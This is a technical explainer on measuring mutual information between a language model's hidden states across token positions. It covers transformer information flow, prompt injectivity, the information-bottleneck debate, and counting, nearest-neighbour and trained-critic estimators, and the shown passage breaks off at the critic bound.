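# Estimating how much information a neural network's internal states share across time

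## Hidden states, time steps and mutual information

A language model turns a text into a grid of numerical vectors and uses them to predict how the text continues. To study what the model carries forward from one point in a text to another, researchers compare the vectors at the two points. They can measure the connection using mutual information, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948. Here it is the number of bits of information the later vector gives about the earlier one. Estimating mutual information inside a neural network is a newer and less settled problem, because each vector holds thousands of numbers and researchers have only a finite sample of vectors.

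How much two vectors can share depends on the routes by which the network moves results from place to place.

### One token's path through the network

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that process text from left to right and predict one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a useful example because its weights are public. It has 36 layers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026). Its internal vectors each contain 2,880 numbers, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

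When a token arrives, the model looks up its embedding, a vector of 2,880 numbers, and passes it through the 36 layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in material from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward block works on the vector at that one position. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues (2021, Transformer Circuits Thread) call this running total the residual stream. The hidden state h(t, ℓ) is the value of the total at token position t after layer ℓ, and h(t, 0) is the embedding.

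Only attention connects one position with another. An attention head multiplies the incoming hidden state by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys of the current and all earlier positions, converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values with those weights. Another learned matrix maps the average back to the hidden state's full width, and the head adds the result to the residual stream. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, specifies a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Those positions get a weight of zero, so no information flows from later positions to earlier ones.

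At the top, the model converts h(t, 36) into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and a sampler draws one token. That token's embedding is the input at position t + 1, where the process starts again from the bottom.

The keys and values of past positions do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Later positions read only these two projections of a hidden state, not the hidden state itself. In gpt-oss-120b, the 64 query heads in each layer share 8 sets of keys and values. Each key and each value has 64 numbers, so the cache holds 1,024 numbers per token per layer, compared with 2,880 in the hidden state.

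### What a later position can read

Layer ℓ at a later position reads keys and values that layer ℓ computed at earlier positions, and layer ℓ computed them from the output of layer ℓ − 1 there. So a hidden state can draw on earlier positions only as they stood at lower layers. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write the set of earlier states within reach of position t at layer ℓ as

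R(t, ℓ) = {(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ}.

Suppose gpt-oss-120b computes a result in layer 30 at position 100. Layer 31 at position 101 can read that result and pass it on to layers 32 to 36. The first 30 layers cannot access it at position 101 or any later position, because every attention step moves information up by at least one layer. Attention cannot carry the output of layer 36 to any later position, because there is no layer above it to compute keys and values from that output.

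One route leads from the top layer back to the bottom, through the sampled token. The top-layer state sets the probabilities, the sampler draws a token, and the token enters at layer 0 of the next position. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) gives the capacity of this route as the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits for 100,000 tokens. For gpt-oss-120b, it is 17.6 bits per token. The token carries far less than this maximum when the model is nearly certain of the next word.

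The token route exists only while the model is generating text. When a researcher runs a finished text through the network, the next token comes from the text, regardless of the probabilities the model assigned. An upper-layer state then cannot influence the lower layers at later positions. Two studies of the same model can therefore differ in which states could have influenced which others, because one used generated text and the other a fixed corpus.

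The lag, which is the number of token positions between an earlier and a later state, also matters. In gpt-oss-120b, half of the 36 layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens, while the other half can attend to as many as 131,072. At a lag of 500, only 18 layers can attend directly to the earlier position. Information from that position can still reach the windowed layers if a lower layer has copied it to a position within their window.

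Designers accept the one-way rule because it speeds up training. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, explains why with the text "Fido is a dog". During training the whole text is available at once, so the computer can run layer 1 at every position in parallel, then layer 2 at every position, and so on. If layer 1 at "is" needed the layer-36 result at "Fido", the computer would have to finish the first word before starting the second. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, had already pointed out that this arrangement gives up using high-level results about the past that the network has already computed.

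Tirosh and colleagues measured this loss by training two-layer models to track the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. An ordinary transformer solved series of up to six shuffles and performed at chance from twelve on. A second model, with the same depth and number of training steps, passed its full output distribution to the next position along with the token, and it solved every length in its training range, up to sixteen. They also cite Biran and colleagues (2024), who studied questions that require two lookups in a row. A model sometimes completes the first lookup in too late a layer to have layers left for the second, and feeding the late result back into an earlier layer fixed up to 66% of such failures.

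Both 2026 papers propose architectures with a high-bandwidth connection from the top layer at one position to the bottom layer at the next. The rule above does not hold in such a model, because every layer at a later position can use information from every layer at an earlier one. Anyone measuring shared information therefore needs to know whether the network has this kind of connection.

### Token position, layer depth and training

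In this field, "time" can refer to token position, depth or training. By position, h(100, 20) comes before h(150, 20) because token 100 comes before token 150 in the text. By depth, h(100, 20) comes before h(100, 30) because the network computes it first, although both belong to the same token. Wang and colleagues call position the horizontal axis and depth the vertical one. During training, the weights change, so the same text yields different values of h(100, 20) at early and later checkpoints.

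Results do not transfer from one axis to another. Finding that adjacent layers share most of their information is unsurprising, since each layer adds to a running total, and it does not show whether a state at token 150 retains anything from token 100. Here a time step always means a token position. Comparisons can also run diagonally, and the one-way rule matters when they go from a high layer at an early token to a low layer at a late one.

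### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory applies to random variables. In a network with fixed weights, the same tokens give the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences, so the randomness comes from the choice of text. When we draw a text at random from a collection and run the model on it, h(100, 20) is a random variable whose distribution depends on both the collection and the network. In generated text, the sampler also adds randomness.

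The entropy of a variable X with a countable set of values measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1 / p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

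I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Swapping X and Y does not change the difference. Tulsiani (2025) derives this in *Information and Coding Theory* from the fact that both versions equal H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair.

Written out in probabilities, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

The fraction compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If they are independent, the fraction is 1 for every x and y, so its logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. Mutual information is zero only in this case and is never negative. For discrete variables, it cannot exceed the entropy of either one. For real-valued vectors, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

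Take a fair bit X and a copy Y that comes out wrong 10% of the time. Y is also a fair bit, so H(Y) = 1. Someone who knows X is still unsure whether the copy went wrong, and that uncertainty is the entropy of a coin with a 10% chance of heads:

H(0.1) = 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂ (10/9) = 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits.

The original and the copy therefore share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The copy is right nine times out of ten but conveys only about half of the bit, because its reader cannot tell which copies are wrong. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, uses the same channel to model a faulty disk drive and remarks that storage is communication in which the message arrives at the same place at a later time, a description that also fits a key-value cache fairly well.

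The figure of 0.53 bits depends on X being a fair bit as well as on the 10% error rate. If X is 1 only a tenth of the time and is still copied with a 10% error rate, Y is 1 with probability 0.18, its entropy falls to 0.68 bits, and the shared information falls to 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits. In the same way, a network with fixed weights will give one value of mutual information on news articles and another on computer code, so a value means little unless the text collection is also reported.

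### Adding a third variable

Two hidden states may share information only because both reflect the same words. To separate such cases, researchers use conditional mutual information, the information that X and Y still share once a third variable Z is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z).

If X and Y are both perfect copies of a fair bit Z, they share 1 bit of information, but none given Z. When X and Y are two hidden states and Z is the text the model can still attend to, the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) measures the information the states share beyond that text.

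Conditioning can also increase mutual information. In an example from Tulsiani, X and Y are independent fair bits and Z records whether they differ. I(X; Y) is zero, but anyone who knows Z can work out X from Y, so I(X; Y | Z) is one bit. A researcher therefore cannot assume that conditioning on more variables will steadily reduce the value toward some minimum.

The chain rule describes how information from several sources adds up:

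I((X₁, X₂); Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y | X₁).

The second term counts only the information X₂ adds beyond X₁. Suppose h(100, 10) and h(100, 20) each share the same 1 bit with a state at token 150, such as whether the text is in English. Together they still share only 1 bit with that state, but adding up separate measurements for each layer would count that bit twice.

The data-processing inequality says that working on a variable cannot create information about something else. It applies when X, Y and Z form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, meaning that Z depends on X only by way of Y. Then

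I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The proof takes the information that Y and Z jointly have about X and expands it by the chain rule in both possible orders:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

Because Z depends on X only through Y, I(X; Z | Y) is zero. I(X; Y | Z) is never negative, so the inequality follows. If the noisy copy of the bit is itself copied with 10% error, the second copy differs from the original 18% of the time and shares 0.32 bits with it, down from 0.53 for the first copy. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a second copy made through this channel keeps at most 64% of the first copy's information about the original.

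The data processing inequality applies only when the later state depends on the earlier token solely through the intermediate variable. The full row of layer-ℓ states at positions up to t meets this condition, because h(t, ℓ + 1) is a function of those states and so cannot contain more information about the token than they do together. It can contain more than h(t, ℓ) alone, however, because attention also brings in information from earlier positions. Suppose half the texts in a collection begin "Fido is a" and half begin "Tom is a". The embedding h(t, 0) at the word "a" is identical in all of them, so it shares 0 bits with the name. One layer up, attention may have added information about the name, and h(t, 1) may share as much as 1 bit with it.

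### Why researchers reach for mutual information

Correlation is simpler to compute than mutual information, but it measures only linear relationships. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let Y be its square. The correlation is zero, although X determines Y completely and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. When two single numbers are jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped, with only a linear relation between them), their mutual information depends only on their correlation ρ. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the formula I(X; Y) = ½ log₂ [1 / (1 − ρ²)], which is about 1.2 bits at ρ = 0.9. There is no reason to expect the states of a deep network to be jointly Gaussian.

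The other advantage of mutual information is that it doesn't depend on how values are labelled, so replacing X with any one-to-one function of X leaves it unchanged. This matters for hidden states because their coordinates are largely arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out in the Transformer Circuits Thread that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A measure that changed under such a rotation would partly measure the choice of axes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) gives both reasons for using mutual information to study how far ahead models plan.

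Mutual information does not change under one-to-one relabelling, and encrypting a message is one such relabelling. A state that holds the past in encrypted form therefore scores as high as one that holds it in readable form. Mutual information measures what an unlimited decoder could recover, which may be far more than the usable information, which is what a decoder of some stated, limited kind can extract.

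Mutual information is symmetric, meaning I(X; Y) = I(Y; X), so it cannot show which of two states influenced the other. In a transformer, we know the direction from the causal mask, which lets earlier positions influence later ones but not the reverse. Even then, a positive value does not show that the earlier state influenced the later one. The states at tokens 50 and 60 may both hold the name "Fido" because each fetched it from the start of the text. They would share that information even if no attention head at token 60 gave any weight to token 50.

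For a given network, collection of texts, pair of layers ℓ and m, and lag k, the mutual information I(h(t, ℓ); h(t + k, m)) measures how much can be known about the earlier state, h(t, ℓ), from the later state, h(t + k, m). It is expressed in bits and averaged over the collection. An average of this kind describes a model's general behavior and cannot explain what the model did with a particular prompt, a limitation that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

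## Choosing the variables so that the answer is not trivial

Computing the mutual information between two hidden states of a language model directly gives a trivial answer. With the weights fixed, both states are functions of the text. If each state is different for every text, either one determines the other, and their mutual information depends only on the collection of texts.

### The case of 1,000 prompts

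Suppose a researcher runs a model on 1,000 equally likely prompts and compares h(100, 20) with h(150, 20). Suppose also that no two prompts give the same vector at either place. Someone who holds the later vector could look it up in a table of all 1,000, find the prompt it came from, and read off the earlier vector. No uncertainty remains, so

I(h(100, 20); h(150, 20)) = H(h(100, 20)) = log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits.

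Any other pair of states that each identify the prompt would also share 9.97 bits, regardless of their layers or the time lag between them. An untrained network with random weights would give the same figure. Adding another 1,000 prompts would raise the figure to 10.97 bits without any change to the model.

The value is lower if prompts share their openings. If the 1,000 texts combine 10 openings of 100 tokens with 100 endings each, h(100, 20) takes only 10 values, and the two states share log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. In general, when each state identifies the text up to its own position,

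I(h(t, ℓ); h(t + k, m)) = H(first t tokens).

The lag k and the layers ℓ and m do not appear on the right-hand side, so for a fixed t, a graph of the exact quantity against lag is a flat line. Any slope in a published graph comes from estimation error or from how the researchers simplified the states before measuring them.

When inputs vary continuously, as sound levels do, the mutual information can be infinite. Let X be a random number between 0 and 1 and let Y = 2X. Reading Y to a precision of one part in two gives 1 bit about X, and one part in 1,024 gives 10 bits. There is no limit to the precision, so the mutual information is infinite. Language models take texts of limited length, which form a finite set, so the mutual information between their states is finite. But many estimators assume that the states come from a smooth density, as in the infinite case.

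### Evidence that hidden states identify the prompt

There was some reason to doubt that real models keep every prompt distinct, since normalisation, for example, maps many vectors to one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are therefore not invertible on arbitrary inputs, but can be invertible on the restricted set of inputs that actual text produces.

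Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different final-layer states at the last token. (A function is injective if it never maps two inputs to the same output.) Their proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a function of the network's weights:

1. The squared distance is a real-analytic function, a very smooth kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
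2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the two prompts. For example, an attention head can attend almost entirely to the first token on which they differ.
3. Random initial weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume, and gradient descent does not move them into one.

There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once. It applies to both untrained and trained networks. The exceptions are contrived, such as a model in which someone has given two words identical embeddings.

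They also searched 100,000 prompts for collisions, meaning two prompts with the same state, and found none in about 5 billion comparisons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, both far above the 0.000001 threshold for counting a collision.

Their algorithm, SipIt, reconstructs the prompt from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. SipIt uses the states at every position in a layer. The theorem implies that the last state alone would be enough, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

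The proof treats weights and states as real numbers, whereas computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested the effect of rounding on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. There were no collisions at full precision or with states rounded to 8 bits per number, and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Ordinary rounding is therefore too fine to make the exact quantity interesting.

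He also proved a version of the theorem for each layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts produces the same state whatever the weights are, or almost all weights give every pair different states. The embedding h(t, 0) in a model like gpt-oss-120b is an example of the first case, since it is the same for all prompts that end in the same token. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's next-token probabilities, which would then identify the whole prompt too.

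### The information bottleneck dispute

Researchers ran into the same problem years earlier in small classifiers. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues published in 1999, describes a good representation as one that keeps the input's information about the answer and discards the rest. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed to see deep networks doing this as they trained.

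Their main network had layers of 2 to 12 neurons and learned to sort 4,096 equally likely patterns into two classes. They divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and used the binned values to calculate how much information each layer shared with the input. This information rose early in training, then fell slowly for most of the rest. They called the fall compression and attributed it to the randomness of training on small batches of data. They believed compression was largely responsible for the networks' success on new examples.

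Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code and then changed the activation function, the nonlinear function each neuron applies. The original networks used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. The fall disappeared with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. They used a model of a single neuron to explain the difference. As the neuron's weight grows, tanh pushes nearly every input toward −1 or 1, so nearly all the outputs land in two bins and the binned value carries only about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading out. Saxe and colleagues also trained on all the data at once, which removes the randomness of small batches, and found a similar amount of compression.

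Without added noise, a network is deterministic, and the true mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is generally infinite. Finite estimates made by binning the layer's activations therefore depend on the choice of bins, which are not part of the network, and different bins give different values.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out what the binned values had been measuring. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true information is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits in every layer throughout training, so it could not have fallen. Write T for a layer's output and Bin(T) for its binned version. Since T is a function of the input X,

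I(X; Bin(T)) = H(Bin(T)).

The right-hand side decreases when the outputs occupy fewer bins. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the internal states for inputs of the same class moved closer together during training. The earlier graphs therefore showed a real change in how the states clustered, not in how much information they held.

They then trained networks that added random noise to every hidden neuron, so that the information could change. It fell in some of these networks, and it followed the clustering whether it rose or fell. One network with constrained weights showed almost no compression, yet it generalised better than the unconstrained version, which did compress. This is evidence against the original claim that compression explains good performance on new data.

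Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, have since revived the two-phase account for large language models. Using 10,000 samples of web text, they report that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 first gains information and then compresses it during pre-training. But the injectivity theorem implies that the exact information a state holds about its context stays constant during training, so their curves, like the earlier ones, must describe how the states are arranged at the resolution of the estimator. That arrangement is still worth measuring, because they also report that models closer to their measure of optimal compression did better on six benchmarks.

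### Ways to make the question meaningful

Each remedy discards some of the detail in a hidden state or restricts what a reader may do with the state. The choice of what to discard or restrict partly determines what is being estimated.

**Adding noise** tests whether states are far enough apart to stay distinguishable under a disturbance of a given size. If two equally likely states are a distance of 1 apart and every coordinate gets independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noisy state gives almost exactly 1 bit of information about which of the two it was. The information falls to 0.49 bits at a standard deviation of 0.5 and to 0.04 bits at 2.

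*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes noise that the network uses in training and operation from noise that a researcher adds only to take the measurement. Goldfeld and colleagues chose the first kind because it makes the information a property of the network itself. A small amount of noise barely affected their digit classifier, which made 50 errors without noise and 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but it made about 2,200 at 0.5. Anyone studying a finished language model can normally add noise only for the measurement, so it makes sense to report results at several noise levels.

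The direction of the noise also matters. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, studied noise as a way to hide prompts from an attacker who obtains the hidden states. When he concentrated the noise in 128 directions on Mistral-7B, an attacker who looked for the nearest match in a bank of 500 prompts succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% for other kinds of noise that disturbed the model's predictions equally. But an attacker who knew the noisy directions and discounted them succeeded every time, so the first attacker's low accuracy did not mean the information was gone.

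**Binning** replaces each state with the grid cell it falls into. It simplified the states of the small classifiers, where three neurons with 30 bins each make 27,000 cells, but it may simplify nothing in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each neuron of an image classifier only two bins, and the binned states still had an entropy of about 13.3 bits, the maximum for their 10,000 images. A state of 2,880 numbers has 2^2,880 cells even at two bins per number, so 1,000 prompts could easily all land in different cells and give 9.97 bits again.

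von Strauss gives a bin width below which this is certain: the distance between the closest two states divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. For states of 2,880 numbers whose closest pair is 1 apart, bins narrower than about 0.019 cannot merge any prompts. Conklin and colleagues avoid a full grid. They scale every state to the same length, choose a set of random directions, and assign each state partly to each direction according to the angle between them. This ignores the length of the vector altogether.

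**Compressing to codes** replaces a state, or a block of states, with one of a limited number of labels. With 16 codes, two blocks can share at most 4 bits, however many prompts there are. Using more codes raises this limit, but simple counting overestimates the information when there are many codes and few texts. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train a neural network to assign the codes and acknowledge that the result depends on how it assigns them. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction of the hidden states, but the features that matter most for reconstruction may not matter most to later computation.

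Even a few exact real numbers can identify every input, so shortening the vector is not enough by itself. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) reduces each layer of a classifier to four numbers before estimating information, and therefore also requires the layers to be noisy. The paper reports no clear large-scale compression phase.

**Choosing a named feature** means measuring how much information the state shares with something a reader can interpret, such as the language of the prompt. Conklin and colleagues use the current token, short runs of tokens, and labels for which of two responses people preferred. A feature lowers the maximum information that can be shared but does not solve the determinism problem. If 500 of the 1,000 prompts are in English and 500 in French, every state that identifies the prompt shares exactly 1 bit with the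 language, even in an untrained network. The feature therefore has to be combined with noise, a coarser description of the state, or a limit on the decoder.

**Limiting the decoder** to a stated kind measures usable information, which is what that kind of decoder can extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that injectivity means recovering a prompt has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. In the GPT-2 Small experiment, an older method called HardPrompts recovered none of the prompts that SipIt recovered in full. A limited decoder such as a linear probe may also better reflect what the model's later layers can use, since they have no table of prompts to search.

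In a deterministic network, conditioning on the visible text replaces one trivial answer with another. If the text determines both states, the mutual information between them given the text is zero.

### Choosing the layer, position, block length and lag

**Layer.** The later state should come from a higher layer than the earlier one if the aim is to study information that attention could have carried between them. Comparing h(100, 30) with h(150, 10) is a useful control because, on a fixed text, the first state cannot influence the second, so anything they share must come from a common source.

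Noise and bin sizes also need to be scaled to each layer. States are generally farther apart in deeper layers, partly because the vectors are longer. In Llama-3.1-8B, noise of size 0.01 would be ten times the smallest gap between states after the first layer but less than a sixtieth of the smallest gap after the last. Using the same noise at both layers could make the last one appear to hold more information only because its vectors are farther apart. Von Strauss found that the gaps stayed roughly stable across layers once he divided them by a typical vector length for each layer.

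**Position.** The safest choice is to use the same position t in every text. If a researcher pools 64 positions, both states may encode where in the text they came from, and that alone can add as much as 6 bits to the estimate. The first position is a poor choice because its state depends on only one token, and if every text begins with the same special marker, the state's entropy is zero.

Very early positions are also hard to compare with later ones. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of Llama 3.2-1B's hidden states on 262,144 sentences, at positions from 1 to 1,024. The entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, at later positions in deeper layers. A pair of states that starts at position 8 may therefore share less information than one that starts at position 512 simply because the state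 at position 8 has lower entropy.

**Block length.** Joining several states into a block never reduces the exact information, while averaging them discards some. Blocks should be the same size at every lag, or an increase in block size will look like an increase in shared information. They also should not overlap, because the same states would then appear on both sides of the comparison.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) averages hidden states over windows of 16 tokens to smooth out the effects of individual words. The windows end at 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens after the prompt, and the paper dates each window by its centre. Dating windows by their last token can make the decay look faster than it is.

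Doubling the lag each time, as Xiang does, covers short and long distances with few measurements and makes a power law easy to recognise. In a model such as gpt-oss-120b, some lags should also be shorter than the 128-token attention window and some longer.

Xiang's experiment runs a model on two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written continuation, and measures the difference between the resulting hidden states. Some runs put an identical token in front of both prompts, because trained models often attend heavily to the first token and a difference there might not fade. If the two prompts are equally likely and the states stay distinct, the states carry exactly 1 bit of information about which prompt was used, at every lag. The size of the difference is more informative because it shrinks roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt.

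Beyond the first layers, the decay exponent α was about 0.55–0.7 in trained models and 0.2–0.5 in untrained ones with the same architecture. As the lag grows from 16 to 1,024 tokens, an exponent of 0.6 shrinks the difference about 12-fold, while 0.3 shrinks it about 3.5-fold. The trained networks' states lost information about the prompt faster, so a trace of the past in a later state is not evidence that training caused the model to keep it. The comparison should therefore include an untrained copy of the network from the start.

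## Estimators that return a value in bits

After choosing two variables and suitably simplifying them, a researcher still has to estimate their mutual information from a limited number of texts. Suppose each of N texts gives an earlier state x, such as h(100, 20), and a later state y, such as h(150, 20), with whatever noise or simplification the study uses. The definition of mutual information requires the probabilities of x, of y and of the pair (x, y), which are unknown. Estimators instead use counts, distances between samples, a trained classifier or a model that generates the data. Most papers use natural logarithms, which give information in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

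### Counting after discretisation

The plug-in estimator suits variables with a limited number of values, such as codes or binned neurons. It has three steps:

1. Count how often each pair of values (i, j) occurs, in a table with Kx rows and Ky columns.
2. Divide the counts by N to get the frequencies p̂(i, j), and add up the rows and columns to get p̂(i) and p̂(j).
3. Use the frequencies as if they were the true probabilities:

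Î(X; Y) = Σ p̂(i, j) log₂ [ p̂(i, j) / (p̂(i) p̂(j)) ].

The result is too high on average. Ten tosses of two unrelated coins will usually show some accidental association, and the formula counts it as information. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the size of the error from the three entropies involved. A finite sample misses some of a distribution's variety, so the counted entropy of a variable with K values comes out about (K − 1)/(2N) nats too low. The joint table has KxKy cells, so H(X, Y) usually falls short by more than H(X) and H(Y) do together. Since I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), the estimate is too high by about

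(Kx − 1)(Ky − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 10,000 texts, this is 0.016 bits for 16 codes on each side and 4.7 bits for 256 codes on each side, where the maximum is 8 bits.

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, used counts to detect groups among 12 small agents that had learned to coordinate. They ran the agents for 150 episodes, sorted each neuron's activations into 8 bins of equal width, and averaged the mutual information over sampled pairs of neurons for each pair of agents. With these numbers, the bias is

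(7 × 7) / (2 × 150 × 0.693) = 0.24 bits,

against a maximum of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Two unrelated agents would therefore appear to share about a quarter of a bit. Averaging over more neurons does not help, because the error has the same direction for every pair. The figure is approximate, since 150 episodes give only 2.3 samples per cell, and a neuron that uses fewer than 8 bins has a smaller bias.

They also applied the method to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 prompts per condition, for which the same formula gives a bias of 0.18 bits. Some prompts described two teams of two people, and the hidden states at teammates' names shared 1.086 times as much information as those at the names of people on different teams. A constant bias pulls such ratios toward 1. If the true averages were 0.05 and 0.03 bits, for example, the ratio would be 1.67, but adding 0.18 bits to both would reduce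 it to 1.10. The bias does less harm to their main result, that the method recovered the right teams in all five sets of prompts, because recovering the teams depends only on which pairs have the higher values.

The simplest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, subtracts the bias. It requires the number of values that can actually occur, and counting those seen in the sample underestimates it. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) describes a variant by Panzeri and Treves that estimates this number with a Bayesian procedure. Both versions assume that every possible value appears many times in the sample.

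*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows that the Miller–Madow correction can fail when the table of counts is sparse. When the table was well filled, the correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between training runs. When the table was sparse, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Three more elaborate corrections also failed on the sparse tables, but they gave plausible-looking values. Those errors are harder to notice than a negative estimate, which is a clear sign that the sample is too small.

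Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the plug-in estimator on codes made from hidden states, with so many samples per code that the bias correction hardly mattered. Their appendix gives the bias a minus sign and adds the correction to the estimate, which would double the error instead of removing it. The formula should subtract the correction, which matters more with smaller samples.

Counting takes almost no computing time and assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship between the two variables. It is the best choice when both variables have few values and the samples far outnumber the cells in their joint count table.

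### Nearest neighbours

For continuous variables, a coarse grid discards detail and a fine grid leaves most cells empty. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replaced the grid with distances between samples, so that the resolution is finer where the data are denser. Researchers know their 2004 method as the KSG estimator:

1. Take one sample (xᵢ, yᵢ) and measure its distance to every other sample. The distance between two samples is either the distance between their x values or the distance between their y values, whichever is larger.
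2. Find the k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3, and call its distance d.
3. Count the samples whose x value is closer than d to xᵢ, whatever their y value. This number is n_x. Count n_y in the same way.
4. Repeat for every sample and average:

Î(X; Y) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩ nats.

The angle brackets stand for the average, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With N = 1,000 and k = 3, the formula gives almost exactly zero if about 50 samples are within distance d in x and about 50 in y. In that case, many samples are close in one variable but not in the other, as expected for unrelated variables. If only 9 samples are within d in each variable, the result is 3.33 nats, or 4.8 bits.

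KSG uses the same distance d for H(X), H(Y) and H(X, Y) so that their errors cancel. Estimating each separately would use a different distance scale for each, and the errors would not cancel. In simulations with independent variables, the errors cancelled so completely that Kraskov and his co-authors conjectured that the estimator is exact in that case. For very high dimensions, they prefer their second version, which uses a separate distance for each variable. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, later proved that KSG converges to the true value as the sample grows.

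The method assumes that the probability density is roughly constant within distance d of each sample. This assumption fails when two variables are strongly dependent. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus noise of size 0.00001, so the samples lie along a very thin line. With 1,000 samples, neighbours are about 0.001 apart, so the box around each sample is about a hundred times wider than the line and almost entirely empty. Reducing the noise to 0.0000000001 would add 16.6 bits to the true mutual information but barely change the estimate.

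*Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) shows that nearest-neighbour estimators need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true mutual information. It proposes a correction for uneven density within the box around each point's nearest neighbours. *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015) explains that this correction amounts to replacing the upright box with one tilted to follow the local direction of the data. The sample requirement is a serious problem for hidden states because two states of a deterministic network are as dependent as two variables can be, unless the researcher adds noise or discards detail.

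KSG needs no training and has only one setting, the number of neighbours k. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) found that it worked best with k = 1. In their tests on variables of one to three dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than trained critics, especially when the mutual information was high, and needed much less computation. The nearest-neighbour methods did not finish within the time limit on raw images of 784 pixels.

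### Trained critics

A critic is a network that receives an earlier and a later state and returns a number T(x, y), which should be high for states from the same text and low for states from different texts. The better it can distinguish true pairs from mismatched ones, the more information the two states must share. The Donsker–Varadhan bound makes this precise:

I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[T(x, y)] − ln E_mismatched[e^T(x, y)].

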